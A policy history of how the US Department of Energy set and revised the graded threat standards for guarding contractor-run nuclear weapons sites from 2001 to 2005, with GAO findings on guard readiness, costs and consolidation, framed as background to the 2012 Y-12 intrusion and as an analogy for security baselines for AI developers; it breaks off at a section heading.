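# Security standards at contractor-run nuclear weapons sites: the Department of Energy's graded policy and the 2012 Y-12 intrusion

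## How contractor-run nuclear weapons sites are protected

The United States makes, dismantles and stores its nuclear weapons, and the uranium and plutonium for them, at federally owned sites. Private companies run the sites under contract and employ the armed guards. The government decides how strong an attack the guards must be able to defeat, writes that requirement into the contracts, pays for the security and checks whether it meets the requirement. In July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences at one of these sites, the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. If a government required private AI developers to meet a security baseline, it would likewise set the standard and the companies would carry it out.

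### Owners, operators and guards

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the sites. Since 2000 the weapons programme has belonged to a semiautonomous agency within DOE, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Security was a major reason for creating NNSA. *Nuclear Security* (2014), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that the weapons laboratories had suffered large cost overruns and a series of security incidents in the late 1990s. In June 1999 a presidential advisory board described DOE's management of them as "science at its best" and "security at its worst", and urged Congress to create a new organisation with a clear mission and much simpler lines of authority. The board would have accepted a fully independent agency, but Congress kept the new one inside DOE, with an awkward division of powers. The Secretary of Energy sets policy for NNSA, but NNSA's head may also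 issue policies unless the Secretary disapproves them, so both DOE and NNSA could write security rules for the same guards.

NNSA has three laboratories and four plants for production and testing as its main sites. At each, a company holding the management and operating contract (the operating contractor) does the daily work, from refurbishing warheads to maintaining the alarms. The armed guards, whom DOE calls the protective force, have different employers at different sites. GAO found in 2014 that the operating contractor supplied the guards at five sites, a subcontractor supplied them at Los Alamos, and NNSA hired a separate company for the Nevada site. Until the 2012 intrusion, Y-12's guards also worked for a separate company rather than the operating contractor.

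Y-12, in Oak Ridge, is the production site that works with highly enriched uranium, so it is one of the four NNSA sites with Category I material, the quantities and forms of plutonium and enriched uranium that get the strictest protection. The thresholds depend on how much work a thief would still have to do to make a weapon from the material. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), the current order, sets them as follows.

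| Form of the material | Plutonium or uranium-233 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled weapons and test devices | any amount | any amount |
| Metal, weapon components and other pure products | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more |
| Oxides, stronger solutions and other high-grade materials | 6 kg or more | 20 kg or more |

The last two rows are consistent because DOE counts each kilogram of uranium-235 in high-grade material as a quarter of a kilogram of pure product, and each kilogram of plutonium as a third. The 20 kg and 6 kg thresholds therefore equal 5 kg and 2 kg of pure product. Smaller lots can also "roll up" into Category I if attackers could plausibly gather them in one place and complete the attack. The worst outcomes are the detonation of a stolen weapon and the building of an improvised nuclear device, a crude bomb that attackers might assemble on the spot. Scattering the material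 as contamination is a less severe but still serious danger.

### The design basis threat

Judging whether a guard force is large enough requires an assumption about how many attackers it would face. DOE sets the size, weapons and aims of the attacking group in a classified document called the design basis threat. Other fields have similar baselines, and this report uses "adversary baseline" as the general term. Much of what is public about DOE's version comes from *Nuclear Security* (2004), a report by GAO auditors who had read the classified text. The DOE document covers terrorists, criminals, spies, disgruntled employees and violent activists, as well as insiders, who have authorised access and might act alone or help an outside group. Terrorist groups are generally the most demanding case, so protection is designed mainly around them.

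The real numbers in the design basis threat are secret, but training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the weapons laboratories, show the format. The example in *Security Effectiveness Analysis Overview* (2015) has eight attackers in several teams, with rocket-propelled grenades, commercial and home-made explosives, night vision and paramilitary training, plus one or two insiders. The slides also place the design basis threat as a line on a spectrum from protesters to nation states. The site is responsible for defending against everything up to that line, and the government either takes over the defence against anything beyond it or accepts the risk.

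The number of attackers assumed in planning a site's guard force is set in several steps. The intelligence agencies, principally the Defense Intelligence Agency, first assess threats to nuclear weapons sites in a document called the Postulated Threat. DOE's security office then writes the design basis threat. In 1999 it adopted exactly the number of terrorists in the previous year's intelligence assessment, but it was not required to, and in 2003 it chose a lower number for most sites. Drafts go to DOE's programme and field offices for comment, and the field offices pass them to the contractors, who can therefore argue about a standard they will have to meet.

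A threat document legally binds a company only through its contract. Under the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (1995), the order in force for most of the following decade, sites had to use the design basis threat in planning their protection, and federal contracting officers had to write the order's requirements into new and existing contracts. The 2026 order works the same way, through a standard contract clause headed "Laws, Regulations, and DOE Directives". When the department cancels an order, a contractor stays bound by any of the order's requirements still in its contract until the contract is amended.

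The contractor then works out what it would need to defeat the specified group of attackers and requests the money. According to GAO, guards accounted for around 60 percent of NNSA's physical security budget between 2001 and 2014. The officials debating the threat know that adding a few attackers to the secret document can therefore mean paying many more guards.

### Detection, delay and response

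The most sensitive sites have layered defences, including fences, vehicle barriers, sensors, turnstiles, badge readers and detectors for metal and nuclear material. Inside, the nuclear material is kept in vaults, and nobody may be alone with it. The guard force has automatic weapons and body armour. DOE officials told GAO that they expected any terrorist attack to be short and violent, and over before outside help arrived, so the guards on site have to defeat it by themselves.

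When a sensor raises an alarm, someone has to assess it, by camera or by going to look, and decide whether it is an intruder or a nuisance. Barriers have to delay the intruder, and enough guards have to arrive in time. The rest depends on assessment. *Physical Protection 101* (2008), an introductory course from Sandia National Laboratories, states that "Detection without Assessment is not Detection." It also warns that a site that sends guards to look at every alarm can tolerate only a low rate of nuisance alarms. Cameras avoid that problem as long as they work.

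Under the timing rule in the same course, detection, assessment and response must together take less time than the delay, and only delay after the first detection counts. A fence that takes ten minutes to cut adds nothing to that delay if no alarm sounds until the intruders are through it.

How early the guards must win depends on what the attackers want, and DOE used three strategies:

- **Denial of access** means stopping attackers before they can lay hands on the material. It suits places where attackers might build an improvised nuclear device on the spot, since recapturing the material afterwards would come too late.
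- **Denial of task** means stopping them before they complete a particular job, such as carrying off a weapon. They may reach the weapon, but they may not leave with it.
- **Containment with recapture** applies where the likely aim is to steal nuclear material. The attackers must not escape the facility, and special response teams must take the material back as soon as possible.

Denial of access is the most demanding of these, and it is expensive for a site that was not designed for it. DOE's guidance on the terms also changed, and sites interpreted "denial" differently until the 2003 standard defined the two versions.

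### Putting a number on risk

DOE and its contractors conduct vulnerability assessments to find out whether a site can carry out its strategy. They bring in specialists such as US Special Forces, run computer simulations of attacks, and hold force-on-force tests, in which mock terrorists try to defeat the real guards. The 1995 order called for at least one performance test a year built around a comprehensive attack scenario. It also distinguished operability tests, which show only that a device is switched on and running, from effectiveness tests, which show that it does its job over the range of conditions it will meet.

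DOE turns the results into a level of risk with an equation. Biringer and Danneels, in *Risk Assessment Methodology for Protecting Our Critical Physical Infrastructures*, a paper from Sandia, gave the generic version:

risk = attack probability × (1 − system effectiveness) × consequence

The middle term is the chance that an attack succeeds. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from an international training course, splits effectiveness further:

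system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

Interruption means that enough guards reach the attackers before they finish. Neutralization means that the attackers then surrender, flee, or are captured or killed. Attackers could take many routes to the target, and the site's score is that of the route it defends worst.

In a hypothetical example, attackers heading for a vault pass sensors at the outer fence, the building door and the vault. The chances of a correctly assessed alarm at those places are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The attackers need nine more minutes to finish from the fence, six from the door and two from the vault. The guards need five minutes to arrive, so an alarm at the vault comes too late and only the fence and door count. The chance of missing the attackers at both is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the probability of interruption is 0.9.

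In a hypothetical example, the standard assumes four attackers, and the guards win nine out of ten mock battles against that many. The attack probability is 0.1, and the consequence is 100 on an arbitrary scale. Officials then rewrite the standard to assume eight attackers, against whom the same guards win only half the time.

| Assumed attackers (invented example) | Interruption | Neutralization | Effectiveness | Risk |
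|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.19 × 100 = 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.55 × 100 = 5.5 |

The calculated risk has nearly tripled although the site has not changed. To get back to 1.9, the contractor must improve the guards until they would win nine battles in ten against eight attackers, which probably means hiring more of them. Even an unbeatable force would leave effectiveness at 0.9, because it would arrive too late one time in ten. The example also understates the risk, since a bigger group would probably carry better tools and get through the barriers faster, making interruption less likely too.

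An official could get back to 1.9 more cheaply by arguing that an attack by eight people is about a third as likely as an attack by four, and lowering the first term accordingly. That argument would be hard to disprove. In *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011), a National Research Council committee examined risk methods for the weapons sites and advised against trying to make them more quantitative or precise, mainly because no comprehensive analytical basis exists for predicting what a creative adversary will do or how probable each attack is. The committee still saw value in structured ways of thinking about vulnerabilities.

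Sandia's 2015 slides avoid this difficulty by leaving out the probability of attack, in effect assuming that the attack happens. With consequence at 0.9, raising effectiveness from 0.78 to 0.94 cuts the risk from about 0.2 to about 0.05. The multiplication is also cruder than real practice. The 2007 course material called its own classroom method for scoring a route "now-discredited" and described how working analysts add detail to a route until it becomes a full scenario, then simulate the attack.

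DOE keeps its own values classified, including the thresholds that separate high, medium and low risk. Its equation may also differ from the textbook one. GAO described the equation only as comparing a terrorist group's capabilities with the effectiveness of a site's main defences. It also reported that DOE had finished a replacement in December 2002, after critics challenged the old equation on technical grounds.

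### Accepting the risk that remains

DOE accepts that no site can eliminate all risk. Each site with Category I material had a classified Site Safeguards and Security Plan, which recorded its vulnerabilities, protection strategies, test results and the level of risk the contractor and DOE were willing to accept. Under the 1995 order, the head of the federal field office approved the plan, headquarters reviewed it, and the site updated it every year. DOE aimed to keep the risk to its most critical assets low. If a new weakness raised the risk above that level, DOE could require compensatory measures: substitute controls such as extra guards, or a halt to some operations until the site had fixed the problem. From September 2003, a site had to report any high risk it identified to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy within 24 hours.

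The Department of Energy's 1995 order also had a procedure for sites that could not follow a particular rule. A site that achieved equal protection by other means could get a variance, which might last indefinitely. If not following the rule would leave a real gap in protection, the site needed a waiver, valid for at most two years, and had to cover the gap with compensatory measures throughout. If those measures were inadequate and a repair was not feasible, two senior headquarters officials could knowingly accept the vulnerability by signing an exception for up to three years. Someone had to confirm every year that the exception was still necessary.

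This paperwork records by name who decided to accept each security weakness. Who may make that decision has changed over time. In its 2026 order, the Department of Energy calls accepting security risk a "fundamental federal responsibility" that officials may not delegate. Contractors analyse the risk, but a federal official decides whether to accept it.

### Three checks, as of 2004

In 2004 DOE relied on three checks to find out whether security at the sites worked in practice. The contractors assessed themselves regularly, and DOE encouraged them to report their own problems. Once a year the federal field office at each site spent about two weeks surveying programme management, protection operations, information security, personnel security and the control of nuclear materials. It then gave a rating of satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory, and the contractor had to correct any deficiency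 the survey found. Roughly every 18 months a separate DOE office, then called the Office of Independent Oversight and Performance Assurance, inspected each site with Category I material. These inspections usually included a force-on-force test. By 2012 the Office of Health, Safety and Security was responsible for both the inspections and security policy.

The contractor's own staff saw the site every day, but they were assessing their own employer. The field office was also close to the site, but it administered the contract and worked for the agency that needed the plant's output. The inspectors were the most independent of the three but came least often. GAO later reported that between 2009 and 2012, DOE and NNSA cut back their inspections and relied more on what the contractors reported about themselves.

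## 2001 to 2003: replacing the threat standard after September 11

On September 11, 2001, DOE's sites were using a design basis threat from spring 1999. It required every site with Category I material of any kind to defend against the same attacking group, which GAO described as relatively small. DOE had taken the group's size directly from the 1998 Postulated Threat. The 1999 standard acknowledged the risk of an air attack but gave sites no measures to take against it. A year earlier, DOE's security office had advised that terrorists would not be attracted to scattering radioactive material at a site that met the basic security requirements.

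DOE had doubts about the standard even before the attacks. Joseph Mahaley, who directed the security office, gave DOE's account at a June 2003 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Emerging Threats* (2003). In August 2001 DOE had asked the intelligence agencies for a new assessment because of changes in international politics, new technologies and a rise in terrorism worldwide. At the same hearing Glenn Podonsky, then head of DOE's independent inspectors, described sites still recovering from budget cuts in the mid-1990s. The cuts had shrunk guard forces and delayed new equipment, and reviews around 1998 had found them too deep at some sites.

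After the attacks, DOE officials expected larger groups of terrorists, bigger vehicle bombs and attackers who wanted mass casualties. They recognised at once that the 1999 standard was obsolete, but took 21 months to replace it.

### Emergency measures

DOE ranks the alertness of its sites on a scale of security conditions. Before September 11, level 4 was normal. Level 1 is for an actual attack on a DOE facility. Within hours of the September 11 attacks, the sites went to level 2, which required nearly 30 extra measures, including more vehicle inspections and badge checks, wider gaps between public roads and sensitive buildings, and more guards with heavier weapons. The sites stayed at level 2 through October and then dropped to an enhanced level 3, which became the normal level. They returned to level 2 several times when the national alert level rose.

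The sites had no spare guards, so the existing ones worked overtime. Sites told GAO that the higher alert levels cost each of them between $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week in unplanned spending. At an April 2004 hearing on GAO's findings, Linton Brooks, then the head of NNSA, put the cost at about $560,000 for every day of heightened alert, or $3.9 million a week. Ten sites spending $200,000 a week each would account for only about half of that, so the two estimates probably include different things.

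DOE's inspector general reported in June 2003 that the overtime had also caused fatigue, made guards harder to retain and cut into their training. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the 2004 hearing that guards at Oak Ridge, where Y-12 is, were working 70-hour weeks for weeks on end. New recruits could not relieve them quickly because each needed a security clearance, and the FBI's background investigations took more than 200 days. The alert also used up money that sites could have spent on lasting improvements. One site postponed buying weapons and ammunition for stopping the kind of armoured vehicle that terrorists could buy commercially.

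Nobody knew how much the new measures had improved protection. DOE officials believed that the visible presence of extra guards deterred attackers. But most sites had tested only parts of the new arrangements, such as the vehicle checkpoints, and had not evaluated the whole set with the computer simulations and force-on-force tests they used for ordinary planning. The force-on-force tests required the same tired guards, and Podonsky's inspectors at first held fewer of these tests because of the guards' overtime.

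On October 3, 2001, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham sent the sites a classified directive to plan and carry out a move to denial, stopping attackers either before they reach the material (denial of access) or before they finish their task (denial of task). The sites never completed the move, partly because they disagreed about what denial meant. Some NNSA sites already practised denial of access and others had planned for denial of task, while most of the former weapons sites that DOE was cleaning up relied on containment with recapture.

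Cost was the other obstacle. Some sites estimated that full denial of access would cost them from about $30 million to $200 million. The directive also called for more testing, and a security official at one site estimated that complying would take as many as 30 full-scale force-on-force tests a year. Most of this testing did not happen because the guards were already working so much overtime.

### Twenty-one months of drafting

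The new standard was supposed to be based on a new threat assessment, the Postulated Threat. The Defense Intelligence Agency led the assessment, working with the armed services, the FBI, the CIA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and DOE. The agencies planned to finish by April 2002 but released it in January 2003. DOE began drafting the standard before they finished.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2001 | DOE and the Defense Department draft a joint interim policy, then abandon it in 2002 because neither wants to act without the Postulated Threat |
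| January 2002 | DOE's security office advises sites to start planning for more attackers |
| May 2002 | First official draft |
| August 2002 | Second draft, which introduces different numbers of attackers for different sites |
| December 2002 | Third draft |
| January 2003 | The intelligence agencies release the Postulated Threat |
| April 2003 | Fourth draft, the first to consider the finished Postulated Threat |
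| May 2003 | Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow approves the final standard |

DOE's draft therefore included the standard's most disputed feature, different numbers for different sites, five months before the intelligence assessment came out. DOE was helping to write the assessment and may have known roughly what it would contain, but its officials had not chosen this approach in response to the finished text.

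Part of the delay came from disagreement over what September 11 implied about how large an attacking force the sites should plan for. James Noel of GAO recalled a long debate among the intelligence agencies over whether the hijackers were one group of 19 or 20, or four groups of four or five. Christopher Shays, the Republican congressman who chaired the hearing, thought the debate should have lasted about two minutes, since nobody doubted that the hijackers had coordinated their attacks.

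The rest of the delay came from DOE's usual consensus-based process for making policy, which typically allows 60 days for comments and another 60 to resolve disagreements. After the offices and contractors commented on each draft, staff analysed the comments, compiled them in a matrix and circulated it for review. Noel counted four or five such rounds. The security office's policy director maintained that DOE had worked as fast as it could, given the late assessment and the rules. GAO was not convinced that the late assessment was the main cause, because DOE had been working on its own document for most of that time. It judged the difficulty of reaching consensus to be a key factor.

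Meanwhile, the sites still officially followed the 1999 standard. The cleanup sites kept writing security plans for a threat that DOE officials considered obsolete, while NNSA largely stopped writing plans until the new standard arrived. Podonsky's office intended to test sites against larger groups than the 1999 standard required, but did so only once before May 2003. For a year, DOE refused to show GAO drafts of the new standard, although Shays complained that the department had openly relied on them to justify its budget requests.

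### The "funding basis threat"

DOE officials at all levels told GAO that concern over resources had played a large role in the new standard. Some of them called it the "funding basis threat", meaning the largest threat the department could afford to meet. Brooks told the House Committee on Government Reform in June 2003 that, as far as he knew, the charge was "completely untrue", and that nobody in NNSA's deliberations had opposed a number because of its cost.

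Some evidence supports Brooks. Noel told the 2004 hearing that GAO had never found anyone who asked for a smaller number of attackers to fit a particular budget. Podonsky testified there that Abraham had raised the numbers in the draft he received, which surprised DOE's security staff. DOE also had no official estimate of what the standard would cost, so its officials could hardly have used a budget to calculate the number of attackers with any precision.

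But Podonsky, who by then ran both the inspections and the security office, also found it "inconceivable" that money had not been a consideration at some point. It seems most likely that cost influenced the debate without anyone writing it down as a rule. According to an internal DOE analysis, political and budgetary pressure, and an apparent wish to hold down the size of guard forces, had also played a significant role in setting the number of terrorists assumed in earlier standards.

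That analysis is hard to reconcile with Noel's testimony that earlier standards had always matched the Postulated Threat one to one. Both can be true if budget pressure was already affecting the intelligence assessment. Noel gave some support for this, saying that people who worked on the 2003 assessment had described concern within DOE and the Defense Department about how big a threat they could afford to defend against. Both departments were helping to write the assessment and would have to pay for the guards.

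"The threat needs to be the threat," Noel told the hearing. He wanted DOE to settle the number of attackers before it considered the budget. If DOE could not afford to defend against that many, it could accept the remaining risk and record the gap in the site's security plan. If DOE lowered the number instead, the same site with the same guards would meet the standard, and the plan would not show a gap.

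### The May 2003 standard

DOE now told its sites to expect well-armed attackers with paramilitary training, who might strike without warning and were willing to die. The attackers might want to steal a weapon or nuclear material, sabotage the site, or set off a nuclear explosion on the spot. All sites with Category I material had to plan for more attackers than before, and the number, which had been the same for all of them, now varied among sites.

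DOE called this the graded threat approach. Mahaley listed four considerations behind it: the consequences of an attack, how attractive the target was, whether attackers could achieve their aim with what they found there, and what resources they would need. DOE used these to set five levels for theft, disruption and espionage. The top level covered sites and operations that handled weapons, test devices or completed nuclear assemblies, and the bottom level covered places such as a small office in a shared building. Sites with weapons or test devices had to be ready for a substantially larger group of attackers than sites that made weapon components or stored surplus plutonium.

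The standard also made the protection strategy depend on the target, replacing Abraham's directive of October 2001. Sites with only nuclear material could rely on containment with recapture, unless attackers might be able to build an improvised nuclear device there. In that case, the site needed one of the two forms of denial.

Before 2003, DOE had restricted knowledge of that danger so tightly that some cleanup sites had no information about their own exposure. A special team of weapons designers and security specialists would examine every site and advise the Secretary, who would decide which sites faced the danger. The team did not brief senior officials until March 2004, so for most of the first year sites could not be sure which strategy they would need.

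DOE relied on other departments, such as Defense and Homeland Security, to stop an attack by aircraft. DOE sites had to consider how to limit the damage, for instance by changing how they stored material, and new buildings had to include protective features.

Sites also had to plan for the first time against radiological, chemical and biological sabotage at places such as waste stores and science laboratories. This reversed the advice of 1998, but GAO found weaknesses in all three sets of criteria:

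- **Radiological:** DOE graded the danger by the immediate radiation dose that people would receive. In a worst-case analysis of one site, a release caused no acute illness among the public, but it raised cancer deaths over decades and could cost up to billions of dollars to clean up.
- **Chemical:** Sites had to protect to "industry standards", but no such standards existed.
- **Biological:** DOE borrowed the criteria from rules for laboratory safety, which were not written to keep out attackers.

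The chemical rule was the emptiest of these, because a contractor could not fail to meet it and an inspector could not enforce it.

### Fewer attackers than the intelligence agencies expected

The Postulated Threat of January 2003 described a small to medium-sized group of well-armed and trained attackers, possibly larger if the group thought it needed more people to reach an important strategic goal. DOE assumed a number of attackers near the bottom of that range for sites with actual weapons. It assumed a number significantly below the range for all other sites with Category I material, about the same as in the early 1980s.

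DOE's security office gave GAO three reasons for departing from the assessment. One was that the Postulated Threat applied only to sites with completed weapons and test devices. This was wrong, because both the 1998 and 2003 assessments also covered nuclear material and made no distinction between the two.

DOE's officials also argued that the higher numbers were for the worst case anywhere in the world over ten years, whereas they needed an estimate of the credible threat to sites inside the United States over the next five. Brooks added at the 2004 hearing that terrorists in the United States could not expect help from the government, meaningful support from the population or nearby supply bases. GAO replied that the intelligence agencies had already considered geography. Their 1998 assessment had given different sizes for groups in the United States and abroad, and they had dropped the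 distinction in 2003 because of September 11.

That reply does not address the shorter time horizon, but the horizon had its own problem. The forecast covered the five years from May 2003, and some sites expected to need until fiscal year 2008 to meet the standard, so they would have finished preparing for the near-term threat at about the time the forecast period ended.

Finally, DOE officials regarded the Postulated Threat as a reference guide that they did not have to follow. They had a good case, because the Postulated Threat itself acknowledged that it should not be the sole basis for security requirements and that policy officials should make the decisions about risk. GAO's only response was that DOE had traditionally based its standard on the assessment. DOE was free to choose a lower number, but this did not strengthen its other two reasons.

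### Should the number depend on the target?

The sharpest disagreement was over sites where attackers might build an improvised nuclear device. Because these sites held no finished weapons, DOE required them to defend against a smaller group of attackers than sites that did. DOE's own independent inspectors objected that the worst outcome at either kind of site was a nuclear explosion, so both should meet the same requirement. GAO agreed with the inspectors.

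Brooks defended the lower number on grounds of physics and weapons design. Attackers who seize raw material still have to turn it into something that will explode, while a stolen weapon is already in that condition. He thought this extra difficulty justified giving weapons the highest protection. The details are classified, so outsiders cannot check how much difficulty the extra step adds. Even if Brooks was right, the step makes a successful explosion less likely but does not clearly reduce the number of people who would attempt one, since a harder job might require a larger team.

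Some DOE officials and a Defense Department official opposed any grading of the number of attackers according to what a site contained. DOE could already give valuable targets more protection by demanding a stricter strategy or accepting less risk there. Lowering the number of attackers for a less attractive target improves the site's score under the risk equation without any change in its defences.

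Podonsky described a 1996 conversation that suggests the same conclusion. He had brought Navy SEALs to test one of the sites, and their commander told him that he would bring as many people as he needed to take the facility. On that view, the size of an attack depends on the strength of the defences, and a fixed number in a secret document will always be somewhat arbitrary. Podonsky accepted the point but still thought that DOE had to draw a line somewhere, because adding more and more security would eventually stop a site from doing its work. He called the word "threat" a misnomer and described the design basis threat as a performance standard.

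The best defence of what DOE did is probably that a department can reasonably decide how much protection to buy for each kind of target. But DOE expressed this decision as an estimate of how many terrorists would attack, so a contractor or a member of Congress could easily mistake a spending choice for an intelligence judgement.

### Which standard applied, and when

McSlarrow's covering memo of May 2003 made the new standard effective immediately but put off much of the implementation to fiscal years 2005 and 2006. Many sites took this to mean inspectors would measure them against the easier 1999 standard until the end of fiscal year 2006. Podonsky's office found one NNSA site preparing to start work with nuclear material in 2003 under security plans that did not meet even the 1999 standard. The office recommended a halt, and NNSA postponed the work.

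McSlarrow tried to clear up the confusion in September 2003. He required new and restarted operations to comply at once, and sites to report every quarter on their progress with existing ones. He also told the security office to issue detailed guidance by October 22, but it did not do so until January 30, 2004. Contractors could not properly judge whether their guards would win without the revised list of weapons and tactics to expect from attackers, which came out in February, nine months after the standard.

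DOE wanted every site to meet the standard by the end of fiscal year 2006. Most sites estimated they would need two to five years if they got enough money. By April 2004, according to Brooks, the Pantex plant in Texas and the office that transports weapons were ready. But inspectors had concluded that at least two other DOE sites had fundamental security problems that would make the standard hard to meet.

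GAO therefore judged that some sites were at higher risk under the new standard than under the old one. Although their defenses had not weakened, DOE was now measuring them against a larger attacking force, and some would need up to several years before they could defeat it. If the 1999 standard was as obsolete as DOE's officials believed, much of this risk had already existed and the old calculation had understated it. Many sites had not finished their vulnerability assessments, so the size of their risk was still unknown.

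On the morning of the April 2004 hearing, less than a year after the standard came out, Podonsky received orders to spend 30 to 60 days re-examining it and deciding whether the number of attackers it assumed should change again.

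## 2004 to 2007: two further revisions and the cost of meeting them

Podonsky told the April 2004 hearing that the Secretary of Energy had ordered the re-examination because of GAO's report, released that day, on the 2003 standard. According to GAO's follow-up on its recommendations, by June the reviewers were studying how sites should protect material that attackers could turn into an improvised nuclear device. They finished by August 6, and DOE issued a new design basis threat in October 2004, 17 months after the previous one. GAO also attributed the change to criticism from Congress and a new review of intelligence.

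### The 2004 and 2005 standards

The October 2004 standard assumed a larger terrorist threat and called for stronger protection strategies. DOE gave the sites until October 2008 to meet it, two years after the deadline for the 2003 standard. Each site had to send the Deputy Secretary a plan for complying by July 29, 2005, and then report its progress every quarter.

The public figures for the number of attackers come from the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), which interviewed government investigators and cited internal emails. According to POGO's *Transforming US Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009), the 2004 standard required guards to repel a force close in number to the 19 hijackers of September 11, with far deadlier weapons and much larger truck bombs than the 2003 standard had assumed.

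In November 2005, by the same account, DOE concluded that meeting the 2004 standard would cost too much and issued a weaker one. According to POGO, the new standard cut the number of attackers that sites had to defend against by about 25 percent, which would leave roughly 14. The Pantex plant, which holds assembled warheads, and the office that transports weapons stayed at the 2004 level. The lower number applied to sites where attackers might build an improvised nuclear device, despite the earlier objection from DOE's inspectors.

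In 2005 DOE lowered the threat that sites had to defend against. If POGO is right about the reason, DOE did so because it could not pay for the defence, which is what Noel had warned against the year before. POGO reports that on January 19, 2006, the head of NNSA concluded that even this lower standard could not be met under White House budget caps. *Detailed Information on the National Nuclear Security Administration*, a White House budget office assessment, is consistent with that conclusion, since it shows that NNSA planned to start the work in fiscal 2008 and finish in fiscal 2012.

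| Standard | Deadline | Attackers, from public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | End of fiscal 2006 | Below the range in the intelligence assessment at most sites |
| October 2004 | October 2008 | Close to 19, according to POGO |
| November 2005 | 2008 at most sites, according to POGO; fiscal 2012 in NNSA's plans | About a quarter fewer than in 2004, except at Pantex and in transport, according to POGO |

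### Ready for the old threat

In July 2005 GAO reported on five sites outside NNSA that held Category I material: Savannah River in South Carolina, Hanford in Washington State, two neighbouring sites in Idaho, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in the same town as Y-12. Since 2001, DOE had given these sites less attention than NNSA's. GAO interviewed 105 guards, about a tenth of the armed force, and checked their training records. It picked the guards largely at random from full rosters so that managers could not choose who was interviewed, but it cautioned that the answers could not be taken to represent the whole force.

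The guards generally met DOE's existing rules. All but two of the 105 had passed the yearly fitness test, and 79 had requalified with their rifles within the required six months. GAO also found problems that the rules did not cover or that sites had let slide:

- **Exercises:** DOE did not require individual guards to take part in force-on-force tests, and its own 2004 review found that the average guard did so only once every four to six years. Of the 84 guards who remembered taking part, 38 thought the exercise unrealistic. Safety rules stopped some of them from running up stairs, climbing fences or driving above the speed limit.
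- **Radios:** 66 of the 105 said they could not always depend on theirs, mostly because of poor reception or weak batteries.
- **Vehicles:** every NNSA site with Category I material had armoured vehicles, but only one of these five did.
- **Protective gear:** one site had a waiver from giving most of its guards body armour, partly because of the heat and the cost. Another expected guards to fight in a chemical attack with masks and ordinary long-sleeved shirts.

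Of the 105 guards GAO asked, 85 had rated their force at least somewhat ready to defend the site, but 74 were not at all confident that they could defeat the attackers described in the 2004 standard. Some expected to be outgunned and overwhelmed, and their managers shared the doubt. Security officials at the five sites estimated that meeting the standard would cost another $384 million to $584 million over several years. The sites' entire security request for fiscal 2006 was a little over $300 million.

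### Tactical response forces

A classified DOE review in June 2004 found that the department's guards were used to keeping order at an industrial plant and poorly prepared to fight a paramilitary group. The department proposed an "elite force", later renamed the tactical response force, modelled on military special forces. Guards would train to move, shoot and communicate as a unit, and more of them would have to meet the "offensive" fitness standard, which required running a mile in 8.5 minutes and a 40-yard dash from a prone start in 8 seconds. The easier "defensive" standard required half a mile in 4 minutes 40 seconds and the same dash in 8.5 seconds.

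To bring this about, DOE had to change more than its threat document. Federal regulations set some of the medical and fitness rules, so changing those required a formal rule-making. Other terms were in the guard companies' contracts and in their separate agreements with the unions at each site. DOE officials expected the whole programme to take about five years, so its full benefit would come in fiscal 2010, after the October 2008 deadline.

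Older guards had the most to lose. DOE had let guards hired before 2000 fill some offensive posts while meeting only the defensive standard, and it now ended that arrangement. A guard who could no longer pass could "fall back" to an easier post, often for less pay, but GAO counted only 110 unarmed posts at six sites with 2,339 unionised guards. Pantex at first classed every guard post as offensive. The resulting fears about jobs and pensions contributed to a 44-day strike there in 2007, during which the site relied on replacement guards. The agreement that followed let some guards meet the defensive standard instead.

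One site had built training grounds and put most of the programme in place since 2005, while others did not expect to finish until the end of fiscal 2011. NNSA's sites received no dedicated money for the training until fiscal 2009.

### Weapons, barriers and new buildings

Sites bought belt-fed machine guns, grenade launchers and armour-piercing ammunition, and at least two considered guns that a guard could fire by remote control from a protected room. But in 2007 DOE's inspector general found that Pantex had not trained its guards to use a grenade launcher that was central to its defence plan, and a year later he found similar problems at several other sites.

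Heavy weapons also brought their own dangers. POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2008) describes an accident at Y-12 in which a mounted machine gun fired into a building and the bullets went through the walls. POGO feared a worse accident at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where a stray burst could reach nearby homes.

Simpler measures were quicker to install. NNSA (2008) listed concrete blocks, razor wire, steel-plated fighting positions and barriers against vehicle bombs. The agency also closed public roads near buildings with nuclear material. The largest projects took years. NNSA's *Design Basis Threat*, a public account of its upgrades, names two: a security upgrade at Los Alamos and the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility at Y-12, the uranium storage building that the activists reached in 2012.

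### Moving material to fewer places

Consolidation could save money under any version of the standard, because a site with no Category I material does not need a force able to defend such material. Savannah River had material in three widely separated areas. DOE told the site to use only one by fiscal 2007, which would free more than 100 guards and could avoid over $100 million in upgrades.

The other sites GAO visited in 2005 had more trouble:

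- **Hanford** planned to send most of its material to Savannah River by the end of fiscal 2006. Savannah River could not store some of it in its existing form and had no way to dispose of it permanently, and transport limits slowed shipments. DOE postponed the move in February 2005, leaving Hanford to spend about $85 million a year protecting material it wanted to ship away.
- **Idaho** emptied its one known Category I store in May 2005, intending to move guards to the neighbouring site. A DOE team then suggested that several other buildings might hold Category I material that nobody had recognised.
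- **Oak Ridge National Laboratory** planned to dilute its material into a less dangerous form between fiscal 2009 and 2012. Two DOE offices could not agree on who would pay the estimated $53 million a year for security in the meantime.

In 2004, GAO asked DOE for a single plan covering all sites. DOE accepted the recommendation again in 2005 but replied with a list of separate efforts. GAO later found that the consolidation plans were still incomplete and lacked the information needed to keep them on schedule and within budget. NNSA removed the material from Sandia in 2008 and set 2012 as the date for clearing Livermore.

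### The bill

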